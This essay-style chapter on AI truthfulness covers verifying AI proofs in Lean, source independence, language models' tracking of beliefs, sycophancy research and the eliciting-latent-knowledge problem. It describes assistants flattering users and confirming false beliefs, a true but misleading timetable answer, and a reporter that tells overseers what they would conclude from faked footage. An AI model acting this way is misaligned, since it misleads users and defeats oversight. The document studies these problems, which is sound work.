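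Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found that only one had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard that summer for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model formalised every argument in Lean.

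A Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in the paper that comes with it, either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

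They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One estimate in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and how they prove it.

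Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, readers have very good ground for believing that blow-up can happen, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has only the written argument and must check it herself.

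Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating faithfully from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't predict how often a translator will make errors on a typical paper.

### Running, measuring and looking up

Computation is the easiest ground for a chatbot to use, since it can write a program, run it and read the output. The output establishes only what that program does with that data. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential estimate of how growth slows in heavily indebted countries. Three years later, other economists discovered that a spreadsheet formula had correctly calculated an average, but for 15 countries instead of 20.

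A computation can often refute a general statement by producing one counterexample, but checking a billion cases doesn't prove that the statement holds for the next one. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. For most of the others, checking cases would have provided some evidence but not a proof.

Measurement establishes facts that calculation alone cannot. In 2020 a team at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, each tested for whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked several thousand other molecules, most of them existing drugs or drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 highly ranked molecules and found that 51 stopped the growth. They named one of these halicin. Other scientists had studied it as a diabetes drug, and it also cleared infections in mice.

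The laboratory test is a good ground because the network's confidence had no effect on whether a dish of bacteria turned cloudy. The 48 failures show why the network's ranking alone wasn't a good ground. The test established only what halicin does to certain bacteria in dishes and mice, so an assistant that told a patient "halicin cures infections" would be claiming much more than the test showed.

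A record usually preserves someone's measurement or testimony, and a reader has to know what its keeper was recording. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The manager had read an accurate record of Bloom's knowledge as a record of what mathematicians had solved.

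### The same verifier, different results

Outside formal proof, every verifier accepts some false claims. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, how far we should trust a claim it accepts depends on what share of the claims it checks are true. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| True at the start | True and accepted | False and accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
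|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 93 | 84 | 91 | 48% |

I chose the last row to match a success rate of 372 in 4,000. If a model wrote a confident proof for each of 4,000 hard problems and only 372 were right, more than half of the proofs that passed this verifier would be wrong. The row shows what happens when people use a fairly good checker on very ambitious claims. It doesn't describe OpenAI's release, which didn't include thousands of failed proofs. Users who are told that a checker is "90% accurate" also need to know what share of the claims it checks are correct.

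A second verifier of the same quality helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the middle row, it would accept 162 of the 180 true claims and 8 of the 80 false ones that the first one accepted, which raises the share of true claims to 95%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same 80 false claims and the share stays at 69%. Two language-model reviewers with similar training may fall anywhere between these cases.

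Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the share of submitted proofs that are valid hardly affects how much we can trust a formal statement whose proof it accepts. Most of the remaining errors are in the translation of the informal claim into that statement.

### When do two sources count as two?

Testimony calls for a similar calculation. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a source that is four times likelier to assert it if it is true than if it is false then asserts it. The rule is

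odds after = odds before × (chance of the assertion if true / chance if false)

The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, a probability of 63%. A second source of the same quality, with its own access to the facts, multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to 87%. But if the second source copied the first, it would have made the assertion whether or not the claim was true. Its assertion then multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 63%.

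Many sources copy only some of the time. Suppose each source, working independently, asserts the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, but the second source has a 50% chance of repeating the first instead. Once the first has asserted the claim, the second will assert it too 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio between these two rates is 1.5, down from 4 for an independent source, so the second assertion raises the claim's probability only to 72%.

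An assistant that checks claims on the web can't assume that pages that agree are independent sources. If ten pages give 1932 for the Millford library, they might reflect ten visits to the archive, or one blog post and nine rewrites. Rewriting a page with a language model takes very little effort, and the wording changes, so a program that looks for identical sentences will miss the copies. Pages written by different models aren't fully independent either, since the models may share errors from their training text.

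A chain of citations can also lead back to an AI system's own output. Suppose a model invents a building's opening date, someone publishes the answer, and another assistant finds that page and cites it. The links work and the page supports the claim, but nobody in the chain looked at the building or the council's minutes.

An assistant can try to trace each page back to a source with its own access to the fact. Dates help, since the text of a page from 2015 can't have come from a chatbot, although it may have come from a newspaper. Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying, which is why mapmakers used to draw invented streets. Two pages that misspell the architect's name in the same odd way probably have a common origin.

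OpenAI's release also had a problem with dependence. The same sign error invalidated all three withdrawn manuscripts, which had looked like separate pieces of work.

The value of testimony also depends on knowing how the source behaves when a claim is false. The Australian Computer Society's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for that verdict without knowing how often the model condemns correct proofs of surprising results.

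Sometimes outsiders have only testimony. Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reported that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Sutherland has a stricter rule for OpenAI's claim that single agents solved problems from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

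### Vague, contested and evaluative claims

Checking a claim assumes that it is definite enough to be true or false. "Millford is a big town" is not definite enough until someone specifies a minimum population or a comparison. A checker that marks it false because the population is 9,000 has applied its own standard. It would be better for it to report the population without judging whether the town is big.

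A claim can be clear and still be contested. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that the accepted status of many claims has changed over time or differs between societies, and that researchers' notions of truth carry their own biases. Still, disputes aren't always evenly balanced. If two historians disagree about who designed the library, an assistant can say what evidence each relies on and how strong it is. It can also say that the council attributes the building to Ada Hill, which a reader can verify even if the attribution is in doubt. Some proposed designs, described in a later section, record all claims in this form.

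The five grounds can settle only the factual parts of an evaluative claim. "The council should have repaired the pool first" depends partly on facts that a checker can deal with, such as the cost of the repairs and the number of swimmers. It also depends on how much swimming matters compared with reading. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can be true, but an assistant can keep the factual parts separate without resolving that question. Mathematics involves judgements of this kind too. Buzzard considered seven of the 30 manuscripts he looked at relevant, and Lean has no command for judging relevance.

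### Who sets the standard?

Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Someone has to decide what likelihood is unacceptable. A judge would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the topic, and how strict the field's standards are, but not the system's reason for making the statement.

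By this test, Archive wouldn't be negligent if the mayor had resigned a minute ago and no source had reported it. It probably would be negligent a week later, at least if similar systems routinely looked up office holders. The minimum standard therefore rises as the technology improves.

The proposal includes adjudication bodies, which would rule on particular statements when someone challenged them, and certification bodies, which would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Industry could set these up itself, or a government could require them. The developer or the person who instructed the system could be held responsible for a negligent falsehood, but a system misled by bad information would usually not be blamed.

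Evans and colleagues worry that political interests might capture the body they propose for deciding what counts as true, and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even an honest body might entrench today's opinions, because millions of systems would repeat them. The paper recommends that the rules target only egregious untruths, that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories, and that adjudicators not bind themselves too tightly to earlier rulings. These precautions are sensible, but a government that wanted to capture the body could also repeal them.

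In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

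On its own, the truth-seeking principle requires much the same thing as *Truthful AI* recommends. But the order creates no independent body to rule on disputed answers, so the agency that signs the contract judges whether the supplier has complied. The neutrality principle also takes a side in a political dispute while demanding neutrality, which is close to the capture that *Truthful AI* warned about. The order covers only what the government buys, so companies remain free to sell other versions elsewhere. They will decide on commercial grounds whether to maintain a separate version for a customer of that size.

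### What grounded verification requires

A check gives people good reason to believe a claim only if it meets several conditions, each of which addresses a failure described above.

- It relies on something the claim's author didn't produce. AI review passed three wrong statements in *AI4SLT*, and a person's counterexamples exposed them.
- Someone compares what the check established with what the claim says. Lean would certify Goldbach's conjecture without the primes.
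- The conclusion stays within reach of the evidence. Halicin worked in dishes and mice, which isn't a cure for patients.
- Users know what a record's keeper meant and when the entry dates from. "Open" on Bloom's website described his own knowledge.
- The verifier's error rates come with an estimate of how many claims were true beforehand. The same checker gave 95% in one case and 48% in another.
- Sources count separately only if they had separate access to the facts. Nine rewrites of a blog post add nothing to it.
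- The system keeps track of which claims depend on which, so that it can withdraw them together. One sign error invalidated three manuscripts.
- Vague and evaluative parts stay apart from the facts, and people can challenge whoever sets the standard. The American order leaves that judgement to the customer.

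## Can a system represent what its interlocutor means and believes?

A timetable, proof or measurement can't show that an assistant has answered the right question. Suppose a man in Millford asks whether the pharmacy is open. "Yes, until six" may be true of the pharmacy in the high street but false of the one by the hospital, so the assistant has to work out which one he means before it can look up the hours. It also has to consider what he will conclude from its answer, because a true answer can leave him with a false belief.

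### How a true answer can deceive

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on her audience, such as a new belief, and intends them to respond partly because they recognise that intention. In one of his examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think that man did it. He isn't telling the detective anything, because his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention.

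Grice later described maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. A speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what she believes and has evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) explains that when a speaker appears to break one of these maxims, listeners infer what she really means. In its example, someone remarks that students said the exam covered every chapter of the book and was very difficult. A colleague replies only that it covered every chapter. He hasn't denied that the exam was difficult, but most listeners will gather that he doubts it. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

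Implicatures also let a speaker deceive by saying something true. A traveller asks the railway's assistant, "Is there a train to York tonight?" The assistant can see that the railway has cancelled the only one left, and answers, "The timetable has one at 22:40." This is true, but the traveller assumes that the assistant would have mentioned a cancellation, so he goes to the platform and waits. A program that compares the answer with the timetable will pass it. To catch the deception, it would have to work out what the traveller wants to know and what he will infer.

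### Calculating what "some" means

The Rational Speech Acts model, which dates from 2012, expresses such inferences as calculations. It assumes that a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and that the listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) is a guide to the model.

Suppose a teacher tells a parent how a class did in an exam. Either all the students passed or only some did, and the parent considers both equally likely. The teacher can say "all passed" or "some passed", and "some passed" is literally true in both cases. The calculation has three steps.

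1. A literal listener rules out only what the sentence contradicts. After "all passed", he is certain that all did. After "some passed", he still gives each case a probability of 1/2.
2. The speaker picks a true sentence with a probability proportional to how strongly it would lead the literal listener to the actual result. If all passed, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so she says "some" with a probability of (1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 1/3. If only some passed, she always says "some".
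3. The parent hears "some" and applies Bayes' rule:

P(not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 0.75

The parent therefore ends up 75% confident that somebody failed, although the teacher never said so. The inference is stronger if the teacher cares more about being informative. If we raise the weights in step 2 to the fourth power, she says "some" in the all-passed case only one time in 17, and the parent's confidence rises to 94%. With the original weights, if the parent had started out 90% sure that everyone passed, hearing "some" would raise the probability of a failure only from 10% to 19%.

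The teacher can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did". *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains that the implicature also depends on the question. If the parent asked whether all the students passed, "some did" implies that not all did. If he asked whether at least two passed, the same answer is compatible with everyone having passed. The calculation above also assumes that the teacher knows all the results. If she has marked only half of the papers, "some passed" doesn't indicate how the rest did.

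A program based on this model represents the possible situations, the available sentences, the listener's prior beliefs and the speaker's goal separately, so a researcher can change any of them and see how the interpretation changes. But someone has to list the situations and sentences, which is easy for an exam and very hard for an open conversation.

A language model contains no such list unless its developers add one. It may still draw the right inference, because writers who know that everyone passed usually write "all", and "some passed" is often followed by a mention of failures. The network could have learned this as a regularity about words, or it could represent what the writer knew. Both would produce the same output in familiar cases, so researchers look for cases where the outputs would differ.

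### False beliefs and small changes

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave the room. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Children begin to get this right at about age four.

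The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new stories of this kind, so that language models couldn't have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In a standard version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed when changes like this one removed the false belief.

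Newer models do better, though not on every change. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model the standard stories. Grok 3 mini made the only mistake, in a story about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers then wrote new stories with seven kinds of alteration and asked two questions about each. Claude earned 71% of the points when it reasoned in text first and 46% when it didn't.

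Every model failed on one alteration, in which a character called Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude's reasoning included the phrase "a classic false belief task", and Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, even though he would be able to see the flower when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Each alteration had only two questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the mistake resembles the one Ullman found three years earlier.

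Word statistics seem to account for part of what models do on these tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that 41 open models gave to different endings for sentences such as "John believes the book is in the", after passages in which John had or hadn't seen someone move the book. Only 14 of the models reliably gave different probabilities depending on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and people 82.7%. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily when the sentence used "thinks" than when it said where John "looks". Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could explain this effect of wording in people, but that the statistics learned by the models they tested don't account for people's full sensitivity to what John knows.

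Conversations are harder than short stories, because people come and go while others exchange information. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can track what each participant in such a conversation knows. Its strictest score counts a case only if the model answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 that year. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun on a sample of 174 cases, in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5 in the original study, which used a different grading method from the rerun.

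In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about another speaker's volunteering in Ecuador, though he had joined the conversation after it was discussed. Some of the other answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the benchmark. In one conversation, Elena leaves, Nina comes in, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina missed the earlier discussion. The model answered that Collin thinks she heard it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This answer is at least as reasonable as the key's.

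### Using what someone else believes

A system can describe a person's belief correctly and then ignore it when choosing what to do. Ackerman (2026) tested for this in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* with a game between two teams. The model reads a description of players who enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. It can tell someone what is inside or ask someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. If its teammate saw an apple go into the bag but left before an opponent swapped the apple for a ball, the model should tell the teammate. If the teammate already has the right answer, the model should pass.

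Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well on every task. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without reasoning in text. The table shows averages for a group of models that had at least partial success, also tested without such reasoning. Guessing would score 50% in the actions column.

| What the model has to recognise | Right action | Right action when the prompt lists who knows what | Right answer to a direct question |
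|---|---|---|---|
| It may have missed a change itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Its teammate has missed a change | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | almost 100% |
| The other player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% | – |

In the third row, models could almost always name the object the teammate wrongly expected, yet they often chose the wrong action. They tended to tell the teammate the answer even when he already had it. An assistant with the same weakness might correctly describe a user's misunderstanding when asked, then write an explanation that ignores it.

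The first row matters directly for truth. Archive, the assistant that kept naming the old mayor, would have needed to recognise that the world could have changed since its information was recorded. When Ackerman let models reason in text, the best ones did almost perfectly on all the tasks, including the one in the first row. Most assistants now reason this way before answering difficult questions, but they may not do so for a simple question about the mayor.

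### When the user's belief is false

An assistant needs to distinguish what is true, what a person believes, and what she knows. Someone can believe a falsehood but can't know one. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models make these distinctions. They published results for 24 models in 2025. Their benchmark, KaBLE, combines 1,000 statements, half true and half false, with 13 tasks. One task is to answer "I believe that X. Is X true?" Another is to answer "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" The answer to the second question is yes whether or not X is true.

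According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward, starting with GPT-4o, judged whether statements were true with about 91% accuracy. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, because they corrected the user instead. The newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs that the prompt attributed to someone else but only 62% of those that the user stated in the first person, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*.

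The test question is strange, however, because someone who has just said "I believe that X" doesn't need to ask whether she believes it. By Grice's account, a cooperative listener looks for a more sensible purpose behind a pointless question, and may well decide that the speaker wants to know whether X is true. The question about Mary is just as redundant, but it sounds like an ordinary reading comprehension exercise, which may be why models take it literally.

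In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found evidence that models answer a different question from the one in the prompt. They tested ten open models on KaBLE's statements, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points less accurate when the statement was true. When a user claimed to be 100% confident instead of 80%, the five largest models became 18 to 48 points worse at acknowledging the user's false beliefs.

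In about 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true. For false statements, only 25% of the answers that followed such a check were correct, compared with 76% of the others. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on false statements.

| User's wording | No instruction | Must fact-check | Must not fact-check |
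|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One sentence of instruction recovered most of the missing accuracy, so the models could separate the user's belief from the facts but often didn't. Since "Yes" is always the correct answer in this task, part of the improvement could come from a greater readiness to say yes. To guard against this, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the false statement while it answered. Its accuracy about the user's belief rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging the statement fell only from 83% to 80%. This change helped the other models little or not at all. None of the ten models was a closed frontier model.

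Nguyen and Salim point out that a ban on fact-checking would be a bad general remedy because it could also stop an assistant from correcting misinformation. The better answer to a user with a false belief acknowledges the belief and corrects it: "Yes, you said you believe the pool is closed, but it reopened in May." A therapist's note-taking program might reasonably leave out the correction, but a pharmacist's assistant should always include it.

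### Asking instead of guessing

When an assistant can't tell which pharmacy someone means, it can ask. People constantly ask such clarification questions, and they also signal that they have understood before they go on. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) calls these moves grounding acts. The researchers had models write the next turn in real conversations, including emotional support conversations, from the same context the person had. On average, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. When models did use one, it was often at a point where the person had not.

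*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) compared logs of people talking to assistants with conversations between people. The assistants were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

Training is probably part of the cause. Developers train assistants to carry out instructions at once, and raters usually compare single replies. A reply that asks "Which pharmacy?" gives raters no answer to reward, while a confident guess may look complete. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* reports that training on the preference data of the time reduced grounding acts. Developers could counter this by rewarding the outcome of a whole conversation, so that a question earns credit if it improves the final answer.

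Whether an assistant should ask what the man means depends on his purpose as well as on how ambiguous his words are. Suppose it is 90% sure that he means the pharmacy in the high street. If a wrong guess means a 20-minute walk and answering a question takes ten seconds, he loses two minutes on average when the assistant guesses, so it should ask. If he only wants to know whether pharmacies in Millford open on Sundays, it should answer straight away. An assistant can also state its assumption, for example by beginning "The one in the high street", so that he can correct a mistake without answering a question first.

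### When the model of the user works against truth

A traveller writes, "The last train's at 23:00, right?", but it actually leaves at 22:25. An assistant that recognises his mistake can correct it or tell him what he expects to hear. Both replies draw on the same information about him, but the second is sycophantic.

An extension of the Rational Speech Acts model, which *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* cites, describes polite speakers as having two goals: to inform listeners and to make them feel good. In a simplified version, the value of a reply is

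φ × information + (1 − φ) × approval

If a correction scores 1 for information and 0.2 for approval, and agreement scores 0 for information and 1 for approval, the assistant should correct the traveller only when φ, the weight on information, is above 0.44. Below that value, a more accurate model of what he believes just makes the assistant better at agreeing with him.

Sycophancy also makes an assistant's agreement less informative. If users' guesses are right 60% of the time, and an assistant confirms 90% of the correct guesses but only 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that a guess is right to 93%. If it instead confirms 60% of the wrong guesses, the chance rises only to 69%.

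Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that five leading assistants were sycophantic in several kinds of task. They also found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. SycEval, a 2025 study, challenged models' answers to questions in mathematics and medicine and counted 58% of cases as sycophantic. That total includes the 44% of cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, which might simply be a good response to a challenge. The more worrying cases are the 15% or so in which it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

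Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often and were more likely to confirm false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Newer tests such as *SPINE* (2026) measure sycophancy when a user keeps pushing over many turns.

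In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Like the reward for the shopping assistants that researchers trained on customers' satisfaction, this reward depended on what users liked.

One remedy is to remove that connection from the training data. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues generated simple examples in which a user's stated opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true, and trained models to answer correctly regardless of the opinion. This reduced sycophancy on new prompts. The program can also ask the model the traveller's question again without his opinion and compare the two answers. This comparison catches some sycophantic replies, but removing his opinion can also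 remove information the model needs to understand him. "The last train's at 23:00, right?" shows that he has an old timetable and may be planning to arrive too late, and an assistant that never saw the "23:00" couldn't warn him about either.

### Does success show that a model represents intentions?

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that language models only appear to share common ground with people, because common ground consists of facts and the models have only patterns of words. They imitate the conversations of people who did share common ground. This argument assumes that language models have no world model, which the evidence from Othello and from places and dates makes doubtful as a general claim. It is harder to dismiss the narrower argument that a model could represent many facts about trains and still have no record of which ones the traveller it is talking to has accepted.

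Results from games illustrate why good behaviour is ambiguous evidence. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk. They played against a computer employer that decides whether to inspect and adapts to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game, and it did better than people in rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths.

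They also told some models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1, with predictions no better than chance. Perhaps the instruction helped by making both models' play less repetitive, since groups that changed their choice more often generally earned more.

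Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategic reasoning to the choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) cautions that a mathematical model can fit a language model's choices without describing the computation that produced them, and that a language model can predict an opponent's next move without tracking the opponent's changing state. It therefore uses opponents whose rules the researchers know, and scores the language model's forecasts and its reports of the opponents' beliefs separately from its winnings.

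There is better evidence that models track what others know. Ackerman found that the more often players' knowledge changed during a scenario, the worse models did at judging what others knew. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on models that answered without reasoning. A model that only matched surface features of the text would be less likely to show this pattern.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined the activations of open models given texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." By copying a small part of the activations from another text, they could change the colour in the model's answer. This part controlled answers about Anna's belief and about reality equally well, so it stored a colour without marking it as a belief. Another part, at the point where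 the question ends, determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or the fact. When the text only described what a character had seen, changing whose actions she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases.

The models in these experiments keep a person's belief separate from reality, and this affects their answers. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs about beliefs in the philosophical sense. Their short texts about colours contain nothing about why a person is speaking, and most other tests also concern beliefs rather than intentions. The last row of Ackerman's table involves intentions, because models had to treat a teammate differently from an opponent. They were right only 77% of the time, even when given a list of what everyone knew.

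On Grice's account, a speaker who means something must intend the listener to recognize one of the speaker's intentions, but ordinary conversation may not need anything so elaborate. Three-year-olds ask questions and understand answers, although most fail the false-belief test. An assistant may likewise understand most requests through habit, and need an explicit model of the speaker only when those habits fail.

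A developer could test for this by asking the same question for different reasons. In one conversation, a passenger asks, "Is the 22:40 running?" In another, the same question comes from a night worker whose house shakes when the train passes. "Yes, but it's full" is a helpful reply to the passenger, while the night worker needs only "yes" and perhaps the time the train will pass.

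## Can training make a system report what it believes?

The probing experiments described earlier suggest that a model can represent the right answer and still output a different one. Trainers can penalise this only when they know the answer themselves, and they often don't know the answers to the questions people most want to ask.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the research problem of training a system to report what it knows about latent variables, which are facts that the person asking can't observe directly. The system's trainers can reward only the answers they can check.

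### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal and footage that looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage unless its computation took the fake into account, so in some sense the system has the information that the owner needs.

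An obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple break-ins, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. But two different reporters do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every training question but differ when the footage is a convincing fake.

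Better training data has limited benefits. Suppose a person sabotages the camera through one of a hundred software flaws and then labels the footage herself. A reporter that imitates an observer who doesn't think of that flaw will get the label wrong, but a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get it right. The second reporter fails only when the vault system uses a trick that no person would understand, which is when the owner most needs an accurate report. Christiano and colleagues also considered giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding, but then the reporter can imitate a person with assistants.

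### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which its developers also see. No instrument records sunshine, so it is latent for the developers, although the system may be able to infer it from the temperature. They represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Arrows lead from sunshine to the measurements, but none leads from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't reward an answer for matching something they never observed.

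Let Y be the fact in question and D the system's answer. The answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if D is the value that the system considers most probable, given what it observes:

P(Y = D | observations) ≥ P(Y = y | observations) for every possible value y

The probabilities here come from the system's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If the system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, then "The sun is shining" is an honest answer even on a foggy day. Under this definition, an honest answer only has to be the system's best guess, so a system that states this guess as firmly as a near-certainty still counts as honest.

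The paper uses football referees to distinguish two reasons an honest answer can be false. The first referee lacks information. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and when they get an offside decision wrong, so does he, though nobody in his position could have done better. The second has a bad model of the match. His linesmen never make mistakes, but he believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call.

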